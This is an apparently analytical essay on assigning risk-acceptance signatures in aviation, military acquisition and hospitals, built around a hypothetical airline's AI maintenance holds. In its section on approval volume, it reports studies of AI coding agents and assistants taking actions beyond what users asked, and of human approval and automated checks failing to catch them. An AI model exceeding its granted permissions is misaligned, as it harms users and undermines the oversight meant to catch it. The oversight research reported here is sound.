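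The Department of War says the right balance between program leaders and technical experts will keep systems safe. That balance is hard to maintain when program leaders write the experts' performance reviews, because an expert then needs more courage to object to a dangerous design.

### Who controls airworthiness now

Airworthiness, the judgment that an aircraft is safe to fly, is a good test of how far the reform goes. When the Air Force named its first five portfolio executives in January 2026, a spokesperson complained that the executives were responsible for results but did not directly control staffing, contracting or airworthiness. Breaking Defense's *How the Air Force is revamping its acquisition shop with new ‘portfolios’* reports that the service was moving to delegate such powers to the executives "or as close to the mission as possible", but had not yet decided which ones.

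Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meink Lays Out New Vision for Acquisition* lists airworthiness among the support functions that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wants the executives to own. By then, the service had delegated about 85 percent of its contracting authority to the portfolios' chiefs of contracting.

On July 4, 2026, the Air Force gave its remaining program executive officers the new title of portfolio executive. The U.S. Air Force lists 17 portfolio executives, five of whom are colonels. In August, Colonel Tim Spaulding, who runs the bomber portfolio, told DefenseScoop (2026) that the change sometimes brought new authority and sometimes made authority held elsewhere "responsive" to the portfolio.

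Contracting power has therefore moved, but these accounts still describe control of airworthiness only as an aim. Owning an authority is different from having it respond to you, because an airworthiness engineer in another office can answer a portfolio executive quickly and still say no. If the engineer worked for the executive, the executive could both press for a certificate and accept the Serious risks that remained.

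The written rules are out of date. In early September 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list still showed Instruction 5000.88 with its original date of November 18, 2020, and no changes. The airworthiness policy dated from December 2024. The Pentagon did amend its general acquisition instruction, 5000.02, in April 2026.

Serious risks still formally belong to the "program executive officer-level", although the Air Force no longer has anyone with that title. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonymous in the service's process model until policy changes, so the new executives can presumably sign where the old officers did. An airline that reorganized its maintenance department would do better to update its list of signers the same day, so that nobody could later dispute who had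 the authority.

### How local rules can move a decision down

National rules on who accepts each level of risk do not specify who signs at a particular site. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which tests engines, aircraft and missiles for the Air Force, assigns these decisions in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), its local supplement to a service-wide safety rule. The complex's commander, a colonel, accepts High risks. The head of a group or division accepts what MIL-STD-882E calls Serious risks, and the head of a squadron accepts Medium and Low ones.

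None of them has to consult anyone outside the complex first. After the commander accepts a High risk, two higher safety offices receive notice within five working days. Under Instruction 5000.88, a High risk would go to the service's top buying official. The two rules do not necessarily conflict, since Arnold runs test facilities and the instruction governs the engineering of new systems. But risks with the same rating can go to people of very different rank, depending on which rule applies.

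Letting the colonel decide makes sense for several reasons. As commander, the colonel is close to the test facility and can shut it down, which fits the FAA's preference for the lowest level with real authority. Arnold also limits that power. Staff may not submit a hazard analysis for review if it leaves a High risk to personnel, so the commander's High-risk decisions should mostly concern equipment, lost operating time and the environment. The safety office must also concur with analyses covering day-to-day operation before the signer receives them.

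Other parts of the supplement are weaker. When a hazard affects another organization, Arnold's staff must coordinate with it and show it the analysis, but they don't have to ask for its agreement. The signer is also the "final determiner of residual risk". A division head could therefore set the rating that determines whether the division head or the commander has authority to accept the risk. Someone other than the signer should make the final decision on the rating.

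For most hazards, Arnold also renames Serious as Medium and Medium as Low. For software, it treats Serious as High and sends the decision to the commander. A more senior person could therefore have to sign for an AI with incomplete safety analysis than for a hardware fault with the same military rating. But anyone comparing Arnold's forms with another base's would need to know that Arnold's "Medium" might mean Serious.

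Local rules like these are useful when they send a decision to someone who understands the hazard better. To stop them from quietly lowering the standard, the airline could let any station choose a more senior signer than the company requires, but allow a more junior one only if the official who would otherwise sign agrees in writing.

### The moral crumple zone

Moving a decision to a lower level of authority can also move the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can blame an accident on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

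One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over at a very difficult moment. Elish also discusses the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A control room light appeared to show that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Although the valve was stuck open, early accounts emphasized the operators' mistakes.

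Elish writes about how people assign blame after accidents. A sign-off can create the same problem in advance, by making a named person responsible for a decision before anyone checks whether that person has a choice. The airline's supervisor could easily be in this position, because they cannot ground every held aircraft and still run the timetable.

Her idea suggests that a signer must be able to delay the decision, fund a fix or refuse. Someone who can do none of these can only agree, and their signature shows who will take the blame. The options must also be usable in practice, so a supervisor whose manager reverses every refusal does not qualify, even if the rules allow refusal.

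Neither competing model fully meets this test. The Columbia board's technical authority could refuse a waiver, but it had no program budget to pay for a redesign. A portfolio executive can delay a program and may be able to fund a redesign, but is also accountable for late delivery, which makes refusing harder. Requiring both a program owner and an independent engineer to agree would meet more of the test than relying on either alone.

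Senior people should not be able to use the test as an excuse. An executive who could have paid for inspections but chose not to had control and remains answerable. The test also gives some protection to a mechanic who misses a worn pump on an aircraft the AI has cleared, because someone more senior should have signed for the decision to rely on the AI's check.

### Responsibility anchors in software built by agents

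Software teams face a similar problem when AI agents do most of the work. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) note that a company can add agents much faster than it can add people able to judge the results. They propose organizing such work around "responsibility anchors", each a person or institutional role with formal authority to accept or reject the residual risk of a piece of software or one important area of it.

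An AI agent can write the code, test it and assemble the evidence, but in this model it cannot be an anchor. Wang and Liu present this as an assumption consistent with current governance rules and leave open whether the law might one day treat AI systems differently.

They distinguish two kinds of organization. In a single-center one, a final anchor can overrule everybody else. A multi-anchor organization has at least two anchors who each hold a right of acceptance that the others cannot normally take away. If *K* is the set of anchors whose agreement a change *x* needs, then

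Accept(*x*) = Accept₁(*x*) ∧ Accept₂(*x*) ∧ … for every anchor in *K*.

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single refusal is enough to stop the change.

The paper's example is an online shop that marks orders as active or cancelled and wants to add "expired" for orders whose payment timed out. Agents could update the code quickly, but a payment might arrive just after an order expires, and somebody has to decide whether the way the new software handles this is acceptable. If different people are responsible for orders and payments, both must accept the change. If only one has accepted, the change waits. If nobody has valid authority over payments, the change is not ready for a decision.

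Adding agents or reviewers does not by itself add anchors. A founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty is still the only anchor. Five approvals on a form also count as one anchor if one manager can overrule them all. On this view, the Columbia board wanted to add an anchor that the shuttle program could not overrule, while the Pentagon's reform puts more of each portfolio's authority under one executive. The user representative is an additional anchor for Serious and High risks.

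The proposal is particularly useful for finding out who really has authority. Wang and Liu would compare the written rules, the software's permissions and what people do in practice. At the airline, the rules might require a director to accept a release, while the software lets a supervisor make the release with one click and supervisors do so every night. The airline would have no valid way to accept the risk until it resolved that conflict.

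The framework is a theory that nobody has yet tested in the field. It also leaves out alternative approvers, conditional acceptance and emergency overrides, all of which an airline would need overnight. A valid anchor can still approve everything without reading it. If twenty agents produce changes faster than the founder can examine them, the quality of the decisions falls even though the structure hasn't changed.

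### Signers for the maintenance example

US rules already require an airline to have a director of maintenance, a director of operations and a chief inspector. The hypothetical airline could assign its decisions to them and to more senior people as follows:

| Decision | Risk | Who accepts it | Who must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release one held aircraft without an inspection | Serious | Director of maintenance | Chief inspector and director of operations |
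| Release one held aircraft after a quick pressure test | Medium | Maintenance manager on duty | Nobody, if the chief inspector has approved the test |
| Let supervisors release held aircraft routinely for a year | High | Chief operating officer | Chief inspector and chair of the board's safety committee |
| Let the AI clear aircraft by itself, with its code analysis incomplete | High | Chief operating officer | Chief inspector and chair of the board's safety committee |

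The supervisor can ask for a release but does not accept its risk. Anyone, including the supervisor, can still stop an aircraft without needing a signature.

The director of maintenance passes the test that the supervisor fails. If each inspection takes two hours, inspecting all 12 held aircraft would take 24 hours of work a day, or three mechanics on eight-hour shifts. The director can hire those mechanics or keep an aircraft on the ground until a mechanic is free. For the year-long decisions, the chief operating officer can loosen the timetable or switch off the automatic clearances.

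A fix can change who has to sign. Suppose the pressure test catches 9 out of 10 worn pumps. The chance that a release leads to a crash then falls from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2 million, which makes the risk Medium, so the manager on duty can accept it. The airline therefore has a good reason to buy the test equipment, but a busy manager also has a reason to exaggerate how well the test works, so the chief inspector has to verify its accuracy before anyone relies on it.

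The chief inspector fills the role that the Columbia board had in mind. The inspector should report to somebody other than the director of maintenance and receive no bonus for punctual flights. Requiring the inspector's agreement need not make accountability diffuse again if each person answers a different question. The inspector decides whether the estimate of the risk is sound, and the director decides whether to run that risk. The inspector is therefore accountable for a careless estimate even if the director signed, and the director is accountable for taking a foolish risk even if the estimate was sound.

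Finding a user representative is harder. The director of operations has the same rank as the director of maintenance and is responsible for the pilots and cabin crew, who are on board if an aircraft crashes, but also wants the flights to leave. The chair of the board's safety committee is less involved in keeping flights on schedule and is at least as senior as the chief operating officer, but is still part of the company. An outsider would give passengers a stronger voice, though few outsiders could judge the risk or be available when an aircraft was waiting.

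The ladder also creates a practical problem, because holds come at all hours and one director cannot examine every request properly. Deputies could share the work, but each would need the director's power to keep an aircraft on the ground, not just the authority to sign.

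## Deciding which overrides need a signature

The airline's AI places 12 holds a day, or 4,380 a year, of which about 219 are right and 4,161 are false alarms. If every release needs the director of maintenance's signature, the director will get a request every two hours, day and night, nearly always for a sound aircraft. The airline therefore has to decide in advance which overrides need their own signature.

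### Stopping without permission

The airline lets anyone stop an aircraft without a signature because a mistaken stop delays a flight by only a few hours, whereas waiting for approval could let a faulty aircraft leave. Requiring a signature would also discourage people who are unsure, some of whom will be right that the aircraft has a fault.

A permitting override has the opposite costs. A mistake can kill people, while waiting for a sufficiently senior signature usually only causes a delay.

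Restarting after a stop counts as a permitting override. If a supervisor could undo the mechanic's stop with one click, the right to stop would offer very little protection. The aircraft should stay on the ground until an inspection finds nothing wrong or someone of the right rank accepts the risk.

The airline should also classify an override by its effect on the danger. Switching off the AI that places holds leaves every held aircraft free to depart, so it needs the same signature as releasing them all, even though it looks like a stopping override because it halts an AI system.

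### When stopping is dangerous

Letting people stop the system without a signature works at the airline because a parked aircraft is safe. But a pilot who disconnects an automatic landing system close to the ground has only seconds to take over, and a nurse who stops an AI-controlled drug pump could kill a patient who needs the drug to keep their blood pressure up.

Where stopping is dangerous, designers need to provide a fallback. The pump could sound an alarm and switch to a fixed dose that a doctor has already approved. Anyone could trigger the fallback, and a named person would have accepted its risk beforehand. If no safe fallback exists, only people trained to take over should be able to stop the system, and the hospital has to make sure one of them is always nearby.

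### The pilot's emergency authority

Some permitting overrides can't wait for a signature either. US aviation law (14 CFR 91.3, eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot the final say over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules in the same part of the code, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency".

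According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance under this authority must then notify controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance. The pilot has to send the FAA a written report only if the agency asks for one.

A hospital could give doctors similar authority over software that blocks dangerous prescriptions. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest could override a block immediately and explain why later. But the hospital should require a report every time. Otherwise, it might not notice that doctors had started calling ordinary prescriptions emergencies.

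The pilot also has a strong reason to use emergency authority carefully, because the pilot is on board. The airline's supervisor stays on the ground when a held aircraft leaves. A late departure isn't an emergency, so the supervisor should have no emergency authority to release the aircraft.

### The minimum equipment list

Most permitting overrides are not urgent, and many are alike. Airlines handle a similar problem when equipment breaks before departure. They use a minimum equipment list, which states which equipment may be out of service during a flight, under what conditions and for how long. The FAA's guide for airlines, *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), gives simple examples. An aircraft that will stay out of icing conditions can fly without its deicing equipment, and one that won't fly at night may not need a landing light.

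A board of FAA specialists develops a master list for each type of aircraft, working from the manufacturer's proposal. The airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and an FAA inspector approves it. Anyone proposing a new item has to explain how its failure would affect the crew's workload and what the next most critical failure would be. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the list has to work, including wings, engines and other obvious necessities.

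Each entry states how many of the items must work and what other conditions must be met. For example, mechanics may have to lock a valve shut before departure, or the crew may have to stay below a certain altitude. The FAA does not allow an airline to write "as required by" the regulations, because that would leave the crew to work out the conditions at the gate.

Most entries also carry a repair deadline, which depends on the item's category:

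| Repair category | Time allowed, not counting the day of discovery |
|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The airline can extend a category B or C repair deadline once on its own authority, by no more than the original period. It should notify the FAA within 24 hours, and the agency can revoke the privilege if the airline abuses it. Any further extension needs FAA approval. Supervisors also have to review how many postponed repairs each aircraft has and why any are late, because two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

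The list works as a standing authorization, but it does not replace judgment on the day. Alexander Arvidsson, who recommends the list as a model for accepting risk in other organizations, cites European guidance to explain that an airline can meet every condition on the list and still have to keep the aircraft on the ground because it isn't safe (*What Happens to the No?*, 2026).

The list applies only until the pilot adds power for takeoff. Before then, the crew must have any new fault repaired or its repair formally postponed. After that, they follow the flight manual, and the pilot can use emergency authority if necessary. The rules change at about the point where staying on the ground is no longer the safe option.

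An airline would need to adapt the minimum equipment list for AI holds. The list works because everyone knows which item has failed. If the AI only reports that an aircraft is "high risk", nobody can match the hold to an entry, so the AI would have to name the suspect part. Most organizations that use AI also have no outside inspector to approve such a list.

### What happens when people approve in volume

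The alternative to a standing authorization is to have someone approve each override. Hospitals have done this for decades with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and usually lets them override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts.

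Wong and colleagues (2018) studied 2,448 of these overrides in six intensive care units and judged 82 percent appropriate. But actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 percent of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 percent of the appropriate ones.

The type of alert also matters. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 outpatient alerts and found that clinicians overrode 53 percent of them. Reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney-function overrides. A hospital that looked only at the overall override rate would miss this difference. With the rates for each type, it could reasonably drop or relax many allergy alerts and make kidney alerts harder to override.

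Alert fatigue leads people to ignore a machine's warnings, while automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, leads them to accept its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. At the airline, supervisors could dismiss correct holds and mechanics could trust wrong clearances.

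AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, can produce hundreds of approval requests in a session. The agent can't run certain commands until the user agrees, so each approval is a small permitting override. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93 percent.

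Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

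The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But low stakes do not easily explain why testers got worse during a session, because the stakes did not change.

If the airline's supervisor recognized correct holds at the testers' overall rate, about 189 of the 219 aircraft with developing faults would still leave each year. This is only an illustration, because the two tasks are different. Requiring a signature on each release would not change the result unless it made the supervisor check more carefully.

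Knowing about the danger does not seem to be enough to make people review an agent's actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 percent among those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't explained by heavy users hearing about more problems. Developers of safety-critical systems were also less careful than others with six of the seven types of action.

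People pay somewhat more attention when the risk is higher. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48 percent said they read them carefully, 21 percent approved by default, and 34 percent had become less careful over time. But 77 percent paid more attention to requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges.

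Users also tend to scrutinize larger decisions more. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan covers a whole piece of work, so it gives the user more to judge and comes up less often.

Some users eventually turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even a careful reader could not have made an informed decision.

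### How standing rules fail

Standing rules reduce the number of requests, but people often write them badly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

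The first group approved or refused every action. The second decided only on actions that an AI model referred to it. The third set a standing rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The third group blocked about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 percent in the first group and 54 percent in the second.

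Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, so most of the rules sent the decision back to them during the day. Participants had individually approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than in a fully randomized trial.

Programmers tend to make the opposite mistake. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written a standing rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

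Even a sensible authorization can be wrongly applied to something it doesn't cover. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A hurried supervisor could make the same mistake by treating permission to release one aircraft as permission to release another with a different fault.

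A minimum equipment list avoids most of these problems. The person who wants to leave on time does not write it, and each entry gives a definite answer for a narrow set of circumstances.

### Green's critique and the case for deciding upstream

The evidence on approvals supports a broader objection to human oversight. Green (2022), a public policy scholar, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing faulty algorithms. An agency can adopt a bad system, point to the human overseer as a safeguard, and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green also noted that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

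A formal sign-off could make this problem worse by giving the airline thousands of signatures to show investigators as proof of human control. Despite such criticism, a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US government AI policy, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the system. Under the first requirement, the airline would have to show that its supervisors can tell a correct hold from a false alarm. The airline probably can't show this if the supervisors see only the AI's screen.

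Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a similar case for military AI in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Suppose soldiers have a report of a threat involving a white van. Any system for deciding whether to attack will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes hit civilians, and reducing one error increases the other. Santoro argues that senior people should set this balance in advance, through doctrine and system design, because a soldier under fire cannot set it consistently. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each decision.

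One objection is that combat is too unpredictable for anyone to settle these questions beforehand. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single stressed operator is unlikely to do better. This is persuasive when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses", but much weaker when the operator can find out something the system doesn't know. Testing the pump gives a mechanic a good reason to overrule the AI, which a supervisor who only rereads the AI's warning doesn't have.

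Deciding upstream also concentrates the risk, because a carelessly granted standing authorization could release hundreds of bad aircraft, while a careless supervisor might release one. A standing authorization therefore needs a more senior signer and better evidence than any single release. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board also put overall accountability ahead of having a human in the loop.

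Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for problems across many outputs and then retrain or redesign the AI. Organizations can use both. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent seem to have moved partway toward systemic oversight. They approve actions automatically more often than beginners do but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. In effect, they give fewer individual permissions and rely more on overrides that stop the agent.

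### Splitting the airline's holds

The airline can use the quick pressure test, which catches 9 out of 10 worn pumps, to decide which holds need an individual signature. Suppose the test also wrongly fails 2 in 100 sound ones, and that for 1 hold in 40 the equipment is broken or at another airport. The year's holds would then divide as follows:

| Result of the test | Holds a year | Aircraft with a developing fault | Rule |
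|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | About 4,000 | About 21 | Release under a standing authorization |
| Failed | About 270 | About 192 | No release before a full inspection and any repair |
| No test possible | About 110 | About 6 | Keep on the ground, or release with an individual signature |

Each release under the standing authorization carries a Medium risk, but the year's releases together carry about a 0.2 percent chance of a crash, compared with about 2.2 percent if nobody tested the aircraft. A 0.2 percent chance is still a High risk, so the chief operating officer would have to sign the authorization, with the usual agreements.

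Under the standing authorization, the mechanic runs the test and the software records the release, so the maintenance manager on duty doesn't have to sign for each aircraft that passes. Signing would mean about 11 signatures a day, nearly all for sound aircraft, and would add nothing to the test result. The manager can instead spend the time looking for patterns, such as repeated holds on one aircraft.

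The director of maintenance would get about two requests a week, for aircraft that nobody could test. With so few requests, the director and the two colleagues who must agree would have time to ask whether each aircraft could wait for the equipment to arrive.

Nobody should be able to sign to release an aircraft that has failed the test. About 70 percent of these aircraft have a developing fault, so releasing one would be about 14 times as risky as releasing an untested aircraft, although the matrix would rate both as Serious. Fully inspecting the aircraft that fail would take about 540 hours a year at two hours each, compared with 8,760 hours for inspecting every held aircraft.

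The authorization should cover only aircraft whose sole open hold is for a suspected pump fault. Its safety depends heavily on the accuracy of the test. If the test caught only half of the worn pumps, about 107 aircraft with developing faults would leave each year, and the chance of a crash would rise to about 1 percent. A mechanic under pressure might also record a pass without running the test, because that is quicker than getting three senior people to agree to a release. The test equipment should therefore send its reading directly to the software that releases the aircraft.

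## Preparing what the signer is shown

The airline's director of maintenance gets about two requests a week to release a held aircraft that nobody could test. The director may be at home or at another airport and has not seen the pump, so the decision depends on the information sent with the request, called the decision package. If the package leaves out something important, even a careful director who is free to refuse can sign for a much larger risk than the package shows.

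### What belongs in a decision package

The FAA's risk policy lists what staff must document when they assess a risk to the aviation system as a whole. The list is a good model for smaller decisions too, although it has gaps. A signer needs at least six things:

| What the signer needs | What the FAA requires | What the airline's director might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | Each hazard, how staff identified it, and its causes and effects | What could fail, and what would happen then? |
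| The evidence | The basis for each estimate, such as past data, simulation or expert judgment | How do we know that 1 hold in 20 is correct? |
| The assumptions | The assumptions made and the known limits of the analysis | What could make this estimate wrong? |
| The options rejected | The safeguards that staff considered, and the reasons for the ones they propose | Why not inspect the pump first? |
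| Any dissent | Not on the list | Does anyone who has seen the aircraft disagree? |
| The cost of waiting | Not on the list | What happens if the aircraft stays here until morning? |

The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024), which covers assessments that span the agency's divisions, addresses dissent with a template for a "Record of Comments and Other Opinions" and a procedure for taking disagreements to a senior committee. But a separate record may not reach the signer, so the airline should put any objection on the page that the director reads.

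The downside of waiting is usually the reason for the request. If nobody writes it down, the director feels pressure to sign but can't check whether that pressure is justified. Waiting can also be dangerous, as with the hospital's drug pump.

The FAA also wants the package to include any risks that the safeguards themselves create. For example, a mechanic who opens a hydraulic system to inspect a pump in good condition might cause a leak.

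For estimates of likelihood, the FAA prefers analytical data, then empirical data, then judgment. The airline's figure of 1 in 200,000 for an untested release combines a hit rate taken from records with an engineer's estimate of how often faulty aircraft crash. The result looks precise but is no more reliable than that estimate, so the director needs to know which number came from records and which from the engineer's judgment.

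FAA managers can also send an assessment back for more analysis or better safeguards. The airline's form should offer the same choice, because a form with only an "accept" button makes any other answer look like a failure to do the job.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia. A faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS kept pushing it down. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA issued a directive on November 7 on how pilots should handle the problem. The FAA completed a risk analysis on December 3 and let the aircraft keep flying.

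The US House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX includes an estimate by FAA analysts that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing more than 2,900 people. The analysts assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), this meant that 99 crews out of 100 could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds.

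The accepted risk therefore depended on a stopping override. One bad sensor could still make the software push the nose down, and the main protection was that the pilots would recognize the problem and stop it in time. If crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail to do this, 15 crashes when 1 crew in 100 fails become 150 when 1 in 10 fails.

The FAA had decided to require a design change and expected Boeing to have one by July 2019, so it did not plan to run this risk for 30 years. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. The fleet had grown to 387 aircraft by March 2019. As a rough estimate, if that many had flown for the seven months from December to July, the chance of another crash would have been about 2 percent. With 1 crew in 10 failing, it would have been about 20 percent.

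The 30-year figure alone would not have shown a signer how large the risk was before the fix arrived, or how heavily it depended on the pilots. Even 2 percent would count as High on the US military's risk matrix.

The evidence for the 1-in-100 assumption was weak. In The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, Jones, who had 35 years' experience with flight controls, describes choosing the same figure for a different FAA analysis. Several FAA pilots gave him widely varying estimates, and he settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable. A different figure could have changed the result significantly.

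Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator test Boeing recorded in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the same kind of failure and described the result as catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, pilots are expected to react in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about it. The test was a good reason to check how ordinary crews responded before relying on them, although one slow response doesn't establish a failure rate and the test predated the directive.

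It is unclear whether the analysis reached anyone senior enough to ground the aircraft. A review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office saw it on December 11. Ali Bahrami, the associate administrator for aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. The FAA would not tell the committee who else had known about it. Under the agency's current policy, any High risk that spanned more than one of its divisions would need acceptance from an official of Bahrami's rank.

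Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft. Aerospace America reports his view that the agency had believed the directive was enough and that "immediate aggressive action was being taken". Bahrami argued that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them in many other situations. That is true, but when a risk estimate depends on pilots, someone has to find out how well they perform.

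On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Flights had continued between the crashes without anyone having to sign anything. The FAA had therefore accepted the risk by default, under the definition it adopted in 2023.

### The RAF Nimrod

The loss of Nimrod XV230 led Britain to introduce duty holders. The aircraft caught fire on September 2, 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refueling and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that it was acceptably safe to fly. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of the independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. Its executive summary, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

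Three organizations produced and approved it between 2001 and 2005:

| Role | Organization | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared most of it | BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the fatal one, but gave the impression that the work was complete |
| Checked it | QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, then signed off without reading any of BAE's reports |
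| Signed for it and finished it | The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Left a relatively junior person to manage the work, failed to read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable" |

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for dangers, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. But 30 years without a fatal fire of this kind showed only that such fires were rare. The permanent refueling equipment had a shorter record than the aircraft, since it dated from about 1989. In 2004, a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

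Three signatures gave much less protection than they seemed to. The project team could point to the independent adviser, and the adviser could point to the manufacturer, but neither had examined the work. The most important fact in the package, that 40 percent of the hazards were still open, was also hard to find. If it had been on the first page, the project team would have found it much harder to sign.

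Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, gave a speech to nuclear engineers in 2017 called *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, the people most likely to know about fuel leaks, had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

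Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by the regulator and the armed forces instead of outside companies, with a major role for front-line staff. Replacing the outside companies would not have been enough by itself, because the ministry's own team rated the fatal hazard Tolerable.

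Britain kept the safety case but changed who answers for it, as it did with the duty holders. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the military's manual on safety cases, makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for identifying and managing its risks.

### The Challenger launch

Haddon-Cave compared the organizational causes of the Nimrod's loss to those of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters. Engineers had warned of the danger to Challenger, but their warning never reached the officials who decided to launch.

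On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal properly. They recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, and the overnight forecast was well below freezing.

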